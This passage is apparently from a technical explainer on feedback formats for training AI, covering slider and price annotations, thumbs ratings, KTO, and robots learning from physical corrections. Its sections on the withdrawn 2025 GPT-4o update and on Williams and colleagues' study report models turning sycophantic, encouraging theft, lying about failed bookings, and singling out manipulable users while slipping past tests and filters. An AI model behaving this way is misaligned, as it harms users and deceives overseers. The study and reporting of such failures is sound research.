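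The slider had 21 positions in the two studies with people, so an answer could carry at most 4.4 bits, compared with 1.6 for the three-way choice. Real answers carried much less. Wilde and colleagues had assumed random errors of about 0.1 in the main simulation, but trials with real users led them to raise this to 0.35. At that level, about a third of answers land more than 0.35 from where the person's preferences would put them.

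The 18 people in the first study and 14 in the second taught a robot to serve a drink by giving ten answers with the slider and ten with the three-way choice. The weights learned from the slider predicted ten further slider answers significantly better than the weights learned from the three-way choice, but people's ratings of the robot's final path didn't differ significantly between the formats. They found the three-way choice easier and just as expressive as the slider. The task may have been so simple that rough weights were enough to find a good path.

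### Two people who agree on every comparison

A slider's units depend on the task, and all gaps too large for its scale get the same maximum score. Both problems matter when a developer must weigh an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that training constantly involves such trades, and that comparisons can't show which ones are worthwhile.

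They give an example with two models and three prompts. On a medical question, model A gives sound advice and model B makes a critical error. On the other two prompts, B's answers have slightly better style, so B wins two of the three comparisons. But if correcting the medical error is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2, A leads by 100 to 0.4. B would need more than 500 such improvements to outscore A.

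Their theorem says that no algorithm that uses only ordinal feedback can find the most preferred available model for every possible preference. The proof needs only two models and two prompts:

1. Model A is better on the first prompt, and model B is better on the second.
2. Two people agree on both of these comparisons, and on every other comparison between responses.
3. The first person cares more about the first prompt and prefers A overall. The second person cares more about the second prompt and prefers B.
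4. Both people give identical answers, so the algorithm receives identical data and selects the same model for both of them.
5. That model is wrong for one of them.

More data doesn't help, because the two people would go on giving the same answers.

The missing information has a precise form. Whitfill and Slocum show that if preferences over models meet four standard consistency conditions, they correspond to a sum over prompts $x$ and responses $y$:

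$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt never changes which model is best, even if the constant differs between prompts. But the rewards must use the same unit for all prompts. Multiplying the rewards on one prompt by 1,000 leaves every comparison within that prompt unchanged, but it may change which model is best.

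Despite the theorem, ordinal feedback can work: if one model is better on every prompt, comparisons are enough to identify it. In practice, though, there are trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), the standard way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The model improved on average, but its fit to the annotators' choices got worse on 27% of the examples.

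The proof also assumes that annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. An annotator could instead answer an ordinal question about two prompts, such as "Would you rather correct this medical error or improve the style of that letter?" The two people in the proof would answer it differently. *ResponseRank* uses the same idea when it ranks comparisons by strength. So the usual comparisons are limited because each one stays within a single prompt.

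Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley–Terry model cannot recover the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose, since people would be almost as unanimous about correcting a spelling mistake as about correcting dangerous medical advice. Most datasets contain only one judgment per pair anyway, so consistency can't be measured.

### What would you pay for the better answer?

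Whitfill and Slocum use money as the common unit. Their annotators chose the better of two responses and then stated their willingness to pay, the most they would happily spend to get that response instead of the other. Some answered on a different scale, where a reference improvement was worth 1. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 of these judgments on conversations from two public datasets.

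The prices replace the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error. If $w$ is the price and $d$ is the gap between the model's rewards for the two responses, the loss is

$$(d-w)^2$$

One of the highly priced pairs, at 6.34, was about common data structures in programming. The better response explained several, and the worse one was a spreadsheet error message. The annotator gave a price of only 0.13 to a pair about the phrase "nuclear family", where both responses were accurate. If the gap starts at zero, the first pair pushes the model about 49 times as hard as the second, whereas in ordinary DPO both would push equally hard.

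Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method always finds the most preferred model, given enough data and prices that accurately reflect the value of each improvement.

The annotators reported that naming a price made each answer take roughly 6% to 10% longer, though nobody timed the answers. If they are right, a price is worth asking for whenever it adds more than a tenth as much information as the comparison that comes with it. The annotators earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreeing with one another, so they had a reason to price carefully but also to guess what the others would say. They agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of shared questions.

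To check that the prices contained real information, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on prices and another on plain comparisons, and had both predict prices they hadn't seen. The model trained on prices had a mean squared error 56% lower. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's squared error also increases when its predictions are on the wrong scale. If the comparison-trained model's gaps varied as much as the prices but had a correlation of only 0.1 with them, predicting zero for every pair would give an error 44% lower than that model's. The prices may still be informative, but a fairer test would first rescale the comparison-trained model's predictions.

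### Three experiments with prices

The first experiment tested whether prices lead to the model that people prefer overall. Two complete language models are hard to compare, so Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Annotators compared and priced the responses, then said which model they preferred as a whole. In this setting, training on comparisons amounts to counting wins, while training on prices also weights each win by how much it is worth.

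Prices identified the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and comparisons in 83.3%. The two methods gave different results in only 48 cases, where prices were right 92% of the time and comparisons 33%. Those last two figures add up to more than 100% because either result counted as right when the annotator had no overall preference.

This is the best evidence for prices, because real people judged the result. It suggests that people give some prompts more weight than others, and that their prices reflect those weights. But the whole advantage comes from 28 cases. Whitfill and Slocum had also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which tends to inflate an effect. Counting wins was right five times out of six, so the conflict in the medical example seems to be uncommon in ordinary conversations. Rare conflicts can still have the most at stake,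 though.

In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the annotators. Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with each method. DPO used only which response had the higher reward, while the price method used the exact difference. The price method achieved a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000.

Whitfill and Slocum infer that prices would be better even if they could collect only a tenth as many. The step counts support this only down to a seventh as many. More importantly, the simulated prices contained no errors and came from the same kind of reward model used to evaluate the results. Human annotators who agree with each other two-thirds of the time would need to give many more answers to provide the same information, and the experiment doesn't show how many more.

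The third experiment trained the same language model on the human prices. The first five rows of the table show how often the trained model assigned a higher reward to the response that the annotator preferred:

| Measure | DPO | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
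| Differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style. As Whitfill and Slocum predicted, training on prices somewhat reduced accuracy on style and somewhat increased it on substance.

Both models, however, did hardly better than chance on all pairs, and worse than chance on differences in substance. The results depended heavily on a training setting that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. With a looser limit, the price method's accuracy on all pairs rose to 65%, while DPO's was 50%. With a stricter limit, both fell to 34%. The choice of setting mattered more than the choice of format, although prices did at least as well as comparisons at all three settings, and better when the pairs were weighted by price.

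The increase from 3.8% to 5.9% is a rise of more than half, but it amounts to only about ten of Arena-Hard's 500 difficult prompts, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error. Their small, briefly trained model was always unlikely to beat GPT-4 often. Wang and colleagues used scores and graded comparisons to train a model ten times the size, which reached 85.0% on the same benchmark. That model started from 55.7%, so its result is little evidence of which format is better, but it shows that prices haven't yet been tested at the scale of the other formats.

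### Prices that nobody pays

People in the study named prices for better responses but didn't pay them. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical prices were broadly similar to what people actually paid. If people exaggerate every price by the same factor, the same model still comes out best. But the result could change if they exaggerate some improvements more than others, for instance by naming high prices for safety because that seems the responsible answer.

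Some annotators may have no settled preference to put a price on. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this often happens with complex questions about values, and recommends checking whether a person's attitude stays consistent. A developer who collects prices could ask about the same pair again a week later. If the annotator names $2 the first time and $40 the second, either price is weak evidence of how strong the preference is.

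### When money stops measuring harm

Prices measure reward only if utility is quasi-linear in money, which Whitfill and Slocum assume throughout. It means that a person's total utility is the value of the response plus the amount of money they have left:

$$U = r(x,y) + \text{money}$$

Every dollar then adds the same amount of utility, however many the person has already spent. Paying $w$ to replace response $y$ with a better response $y'$ is worthwhile if $w \le r(x,y') - r(x,y)$, so the highest acceptable price equals the difference in reward. Treating the value of a dollar as constant is a reasonable approximation for small sums. A person who would pay \$5 for one improvement and \$1 for another probably values the first about five times as much.

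It fails for catastrophic harms, because nobody can pay more than they have. Suppose, for illustration, that a person has $1,000 and that each further dollar they give up hurts more than the last, so that their utility from money is its natural logarithm. To avoid a harm of size $h$, they would pay up to

$$1000\,(1-e^{-h})$$

| Size of the harm | Highest price |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | $1.00 |
| 0.1 | $95 |
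| 1 | $632 |
| 10 | $999.95 |
| 100 | just under $1,000 |

The harm in the last row is ten times as large as in the row before it, but the price is less than five cents higher. A training method that adds up prices would give 2,000 one-dollar improvements in style twice as much weight as preventing the worst harm. But the person's utilities are 2 for all those improvements together and 100 for preventing the harm.

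Putting different people's prices on one scale can cause a similar loss. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's prices by their standard deviation, so that annotators who name high prices don't outweigh those who name low ones. But a single extreme price also raises the standard deviation. Suppose two annotators each price 99 improvements at $1, then the first prices the hundredth at $1,000 and the second at $10. After the division, the two large prices become about 10 and 11, so preventing a catastrophe counts about as much as preventing a modest error. The first annotator's other prices shrink almost to zero.

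Prices also leave out anyone who isn't paying. Whitfill and Slocum want to learn the developer's preference, but their instructions asked annotators how much they themselves would spend. If a reply helps someone poison a neighbour, the user may value it highly, but the data won't include what the neighbour would pay to prevent it. Annotators could try to price the harm to other people, but they would need instructions to do so and some idea of how many people the reply might affect.

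Whitfill and Slocum suggest choices between lotteries as another way to measure the strength of a preference. An annotator might say what risk of the medical error they would accept in exchange for a guaranteed improvement in style. With the values from their example, 100 and 0.2, the highest acceptable risk is about one in 500. The annotator's wealth doesn't limit the answer, and each question is an ordinary comparison between two options. But the probabilities become very small for the worst harms, so to show that one harm is ten times as bad as another, an annotator may have to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in ten million.

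## Thumbs up and thumbs down: the GPT-4o update withdrawn in 2025

A thumbs-up takes one click from someone who was already using the product, whereas a question about lotteries requires careful thought to answer. The developer needs only one response, which the user has already read, and pays nothing for the rating. The rated responses are also to questions that people really ask.

Thumbs ratings are also attractive because they can be collected in large numbers. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each of them read ten replies a week and rated one in a thousand, OpenAI would collect 5 million ratings a week. By comparison, InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

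### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it sought users' approval by flattering and agreeing with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on the night of 27 April by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

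OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The second, on 2 May, gave more detail about the training. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory of past conversations, and used fresher data.

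OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so OpenAI thought this feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

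*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the withdrawal, reports that OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is a firmer claim than OpenAI itself made. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes an experiment that removed the ratings and kept the other changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

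A useful signal can make training encourage flattery if it is given enough weight. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the primary reward is 1 point higher for a frank reply than for a flattering one, while the thumbs signal is 2 points higher for the flattering reply. If the thumbs signal has a quarter of the total weight, the frank reply leads by 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 points. If it has 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 points. Training switches from discouraging flattery to encouraging it when the thumbs signal's share passes one third.

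The updated model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, but none of these tracked sycophancy as part of the launch process. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results. OpenAI released the update because of that result and later called this the wrong decision.

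The A/B test was a poor check on this change because one of its measures was the rate of thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of feedback that the update had used in training. If users give flattering answers a thumbs up, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the test.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model first.

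### Training on single good and bad labels

Ordinary preference training needs two responses to the same prompt, but a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down has usually seen only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for training on single responses labelled good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

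KTO starts from how much more likely training has made a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$r = \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before. The method compares $r$ with a reference point $z$, which is the average of $r$ over the replies that the model would now give. With equal weights on good and bad examples, the loss for one label is

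$$1-\sigma\big(\beta(r-z)\big) \text{ if good}, \qquad 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z-r)\big) \text{ if bad}$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The reference point takes the place of the second response, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the curve levels off.

Generating enough replies to calculate $z$ would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt with a reply to a different prompt and averaging $r$ over these mismatched pairs. If training makes all sorts of text more likely, $z$ rises along with $r$ and the loss doesn't improve. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this forces the model to learn what makes the good replies good.

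KTO also treats surprising labels differently from DPO, which trains on comparisons. The table shows how strongly one label pushes the model towards a good reply, depending on how far training already favours that reply. This is measured by $\beta(r-z)$ for KTO and by the gap between the two responses for DPO.

| Position before the label | Push in KTO | Push in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (model strongly disfavours the reply) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
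| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 (model strongly favours the reply) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

KTO therefore largely ignores labels that contradict what the model has learned. This protects training from careless clicks, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also ignore difficult examples that the model needs.

Their experiments used existing preference data, with the preferred response in each pair labelled good and the other bad. They trained the same starting model on one dataset with each method and report these percentages of correct answers:

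| Test | DPO | KTO, both responses | KTO, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| Difficult reasoning | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| General knowledge | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| Programming | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |

The last column is the most relevant to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the model was trained on only one response per prompt. On a second dataset, keeping one response per prompt removed 72% of the data. The model trained on the remaining data beat the dataset's reference replies 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

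KTO also worked with imbalanced data. A model trained with KTO after 90% of the good examples were removed still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full set, as long as the remaining good examples had about 13 times the weight of the bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when comparisons contain little noise and few contradictions. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

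These results show that an algorithm can learn as well from single labels as from pairs. But the labels came from preference datasets, so the results don't show that a user's voluntary click is as good as an annotator's judgment.

### What one click leaves out

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) includes a conversation from a simulated experiment that shows how much a thumbs up or thumbs down can leave out. A pharmacist with a gambling problem wonders about taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets, planning to replace it when she wins. The chatbot calls the plan clever and advises her to keep an eye on the inventory so that nobody notices.

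Suppose she clicks thumbs up. The click doesn't show whether she liked the warmth, the permission or the practical advice. It also doesn't show how much the reply mattered to her, because it counts the same as a click for a decent soup recipe. She clicks before anyone finds the shelves empty, and by next month she may bitterly regret having asked. The pharmacy's owner and its patients might object too, but they can't rate the reply.

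In real products, it is often unclear which part of a conversation a click refers to. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated retraining of a chatbot for social conversation, found that users often leave a useful clarifying question unrated and click on the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs therefore preferred long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, during the thanks and good wishes. The model also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier, rather than on the latest reply.

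### Who clicks

Most users never click either button, and those who do aren't a random sample. Suppose that 80% of replies satisfy the user, 2% of satisfied users click thumbs up, and 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs down. Out of 1,000 replies, the developer receives 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, so 44% of the clicks are positive.

More clicks wouldn't fix this, because quite different situations produce the same counts:

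| Replies that satisfy | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click | Thumbs up per 1,000 | Thumbs down per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 10% | 16 | 20 |
| 40% | 4% | 3.3% | 16 | 20 |

The developer observes two numbers and has three unknowns, so the true quality isn't identifiable from the clicks alone.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, measured the possible error in a simulation. They took about 10,000 replies that GPT-4 had already scored, counted 62.5% of them as good, and varied how much more often dissatisfied users clicked. The plain average of the clicks was off by 2.5 percentage points when satisfaction had no effect on clicking. It was off by 36 points when dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to click, and by 43 percentage points when they were up to thirty times as likely.

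Sorting the replies by topic and fitting more elaborate statistical models still left the estimates off by 22 to 33 points at the tenfold setting. The estimate improved only when Morandi and Viswanathan added assumptions about how often each kind of user clicks. It then came to 54.8%, with a plausible range from 38% to 72%.

Even this result makes the method look better than it is, because the method assumed that satisfied users typically click 7% of the time, which was also the average rate built into the simulation. Operators can't read the necessary rates off a dashboard, although Morandi and Viswanathan say they can. A dashboard shows how many thumbs up arrived, but the share of satisfied users who clicked also depends on how many users were satisfied, which is unknown. A developer would have to survey a random sample of users, including those who don't normally click.

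*CharacterFlywheel* found that the ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict which button users click fairly well by recognising the type of conversation, without learning what makes a reply good. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) adds that users who don't react may still be satisfied. Treating every reply without a reaction as bad therefore mislabels many good replies.

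### A live test with heart emojis

Meta ran an experiment on real users that varied only the weight of a user signal, which OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update don't provide. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot, a heart that users can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of replies received one, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict hearts, counting a missing heart as a negative label.

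They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain is 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain is much less certain, with a plausible range of about 1% to 19%.

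The chatbot became more cheerful and learned to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart in the training data. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. With the highest weight on hearts, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

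The reward model for hearts also gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely give a refusal a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Yet across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users actually gave hearts, so it predicted clicks very well without reliably measuring the quality of an answer.

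### Simulated users who can be manipulated

Williams and colleagues looked for worse outcomes than flattery. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with repeated rounds of KTO. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. At first, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. The model learned different tactics in four settings:

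- **Therapy:** users wanted support for habits such as heavy drinking or theft, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice:** users were undecided about trying something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it at first. The model learned to leave out the risks.
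- **Politics:** the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

These habits appeared within a few rounds, although the model had started with safety training and behaved well in almost all situations. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of gameable users in the therapy setting. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart because it received a short profile of each user. If it had treated everyone alike, encouraging theft would have put off 98% of users.

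The profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or dependent, which made them easy to identify. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the model did not need such an obvious clue. It learned even faster when the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. When the opening messages were identical, it used the rest of the conversation to tell the users apart, though less accurately. In that test, it behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.

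The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. This improved the model's scores on public tests but made little difference to the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total.

The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the therapy setting, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead raised doubts about whether the user should travel, and the filter often missed this.

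Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. OpenAI's new sycophancy tests could also miss such a change if they measure how a model treats a typical user.

No real people took part in the experiment, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to find users whose feedback can be gamed, even when they are uncommon, but it can't show how many such users a real chatbot has.

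### How far the signal can be repaired

Careless clicking is the easiest fault to correct. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two responses from models of different strength. If the stronger model's response is better a fraction $\mu$ of the time, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

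$$\frac12 + \eta\left(\mu - \frac12\right)$$

With $\mu = 0.74$, a fully attentive user ($\eta = 1$) picks the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user who clicks at random ($\eta = 0$) picks it in about 25. The developer can estimate each user's attentiveness from these counts, without checking any answers, and drop the least attentive users.

In simulations with 400 users, dropping the bottom fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate over its starting point by 1 to 6 percentage points. Dropping them made no difference when both responses came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then look alike.

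The filter doesn't address the problem that OpenAI described, because a user who reads both responses closely and prefers the flattering one may still count as attentive. It also removes answers from users who read just as closely but usually prefer the weaker model's style, because they look careless. The method needs a second response, so it saves less effort than thumbs do.

Users' follow-up messages can supply some of the reasons that a thumbs up or down leaves out. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, compared training on the content of these messages, such as a request for clarification, with training only on whether they were positive or negative. Using the content helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute much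 of the apparent weakness of user feedback to the way it is tested. In their experiments, models that saw the feedback fixed the user's problem much more often. But when only the feedback had made the fix possible, the language models acting as judges often preferred the version that was still wrong. This is good evidence for written feedback, which lets users explain what went wrong, but not for a thumbs up or down alone.

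Developers can also give clicks less weight. After an unsuccessful experiment, *CharacterFlywheel*'s developers stopped training directly on predicted thumbs and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. Han and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, counting hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. That should prevent the needless goodbyes if they lower the helpfulness score.

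OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The obvious measure is whether they come back, but Han and colleagues warn that such distant outcomes are much harder to predict from a single reply. Coming back is also an ambiguous sign, since the pharmacist might return every day because the chatbot keeps telling her that she is about to win.

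## Corrections and marked passages: changing the behaviour itself

A person who corrects the behaviour supplies part of the better version, whereas a thumbs down gives no hint of what a better reply would look like. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that carries a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. A person sitting nearby notices that the mug would break if it slipped from that height, and pushes the arm down.

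Most robots treat such a push as a disturbance. They give way so that nobody gets hurt, then return to the planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing until the mug reaches the table. Bajcsy and colleagues treat the push as evidence that the robot's reward function is wrong. Their robot changes it and replans the rest of the movement during the task.

### From a push to new weights

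The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's height and its tilt. If $\Phi(\xi)$ is the vector of feature totals along a path $\xi$, and $\theta$ is the vector of weights, the path's reward is $\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. A push affects only one moment, so the robot bends the surrounding stretch of its planned path $\xi_R$ to match, producing a changed path $\xi_H$.

Comparing the changed path with the result of every other possible push would take too long during a movement, so Bajcsy and colleagues compare it only with the planned path. The robot looks for weights that favour the changed path as much as possible without straying far from its current weights $\hat\theta$:

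$$\max_\theta \;\; \theta \cdot \big[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big] - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \alpha\big[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. If the changed path has more of a feature, that feature's weight goes up, and if it has less, the weight goes down. In the Bradley–Terry update, an answer that the model already expects changes very little. Here the step doesn't shrink as the robot learns, so the weights keep moving until the person is satisfied and stops pushing.

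Bajcsy and colleagues tested this with ten people, who had to make a robot arm keep a cup upright, carry it lower or steer it clear of a laptop. People pushed the learning robot less hard and for less time than one that returned to its original path. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, but didn't find it more predictable. The tasks were easy to learn, because the researchers chose the preference, showed it to the participants beforehand and gave the robot only two features, including the one that needed fixing.

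Changing the weights also affects parts of the path that nobody touched. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared this method in simulation with one that bends the path after each push but learns nothing about the reward. The robot that learned avoided a laptop by itself after four corrections. The other robot needed more because each push fixed only the nearby part of the path.

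### Pushes that change too much

A robot arm has many joints, and a person who pushes it down may also twist the cup. In the example below, each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the step size is 1. The robot starts with zero weight on height and a penalty on tilt.

| | Height | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Path after the push | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Change | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Weight before the push | 0 | −0.5 |
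| New weight, updating both features | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| New weight, updating only height | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Updating both weights teaches the robot to carry the mug lower, but also to put less priority on avoiding spills. It will tilt the mug up to 0.1 more to carry it 0.1 lower. Updating only the height weight would reduce that limit to 0.06.

Losey and colleagues therefore let each push change only one weight, that of the feature the push changed most. They first tested the rule on a simulated person who wanted a cup carried lower but tended to pull it towards their body by mistake. This person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 moments when each push changed every weight, and at 3.56 when it changed only one. With a simulated person who made no mistakes, the two rules performed equally well.

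Twelve people then tried both rules on a real robot arm. When the height and the tilt were both wrong at the start, updating one weight at a time led to clearly better final weights. When only the height was wrong, the one-at-a-time rule protected the tilt weight, which was already right, but learned the height less accurately, probably because some pushes twisted the cup more than they lowered it. If the push in the table had added 0.4 of tilt, the rule would have ignored the height and learned only the mistake. Across both tasks, the one-at-a-time rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction and people felt less need to undo earlier corrections, but they didn't push less hard or for less time.

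Sometimes one correction makes sense only together with the next. A person might pull a robot's arm away from a shelf, which brings it too close to a lamp, and then push it clear of the lamp. A robot that learns from the first correction alone could conclude that the person wants the arm near lamps. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li and Canberk, 2021) models a person who weighs an immediate improvement against a better result later. People conveyed their preferences better when the robot considered the whole sequence of corrections than when it learned from each correction separately or only from the final path.

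### Features the robot doesn't have

Both update rules assume that the person cares about something the robot can represent. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body because it comes too close. The robot has a feature for its distance from the table but none for its distance from people. Because the push happens to lower the arm, the robot learns to stay close to the table, which she never asked for.

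Their remedy is to check whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change that the robot noticed. The robot calculates $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push $u$:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\big(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\big)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of joints, and $\hat\beta$ estimates how reliably the person is acting on the features in the robot's model. For example, a person might lower a seven-joint arm by pushing mostly sideways with a strength of 5, when a downward push of 1 would have lowered it just as much. $\hat\beta$ is then about 0.15. If the person had instead pushed almost straight down with a strength of 1.2, it would be about 8. A low value suggests that the person wanted something those features don't capture, so the robot changes its weights very little.

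To find out which values of $\hat\beta$ to expect, Bobu and colleagues recorded 12 people correcting a robot arm that wasn't learning. They calculated $\hat\beta$ for the same pushes twice, once with the relevant feature in the robot's model and once without it. The values were much closer to zero without the feature, but the pushes still changed the other features enough to mislead a robot that didn't discount them.

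In a second study with 12 people, the cautious robot stayed significantly closer to the desired behaviour when it lacked the relevant feature, but caution made no difference when it had the feature. The method can't always distinguish a missing feature from a clumsy push, so a robot could ignore a valid but clumsy correction.

Caution only stops the robot from learning something false. It doesn't teach the robot to keep its distance from people, so the person has to keep holding the arm away until somebody adds the feature.

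Giving the robot more features at the start makes gaps in its feature set rarer but harder to detect. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) that a rich model can often explain a push fairly well even when it lacks the feature the person cared about. The poor fit then looks like slight clumsiness in the push. Only many varied corrections would reveal the problem, because each can fit some set of feature weights while no single set fits them all.

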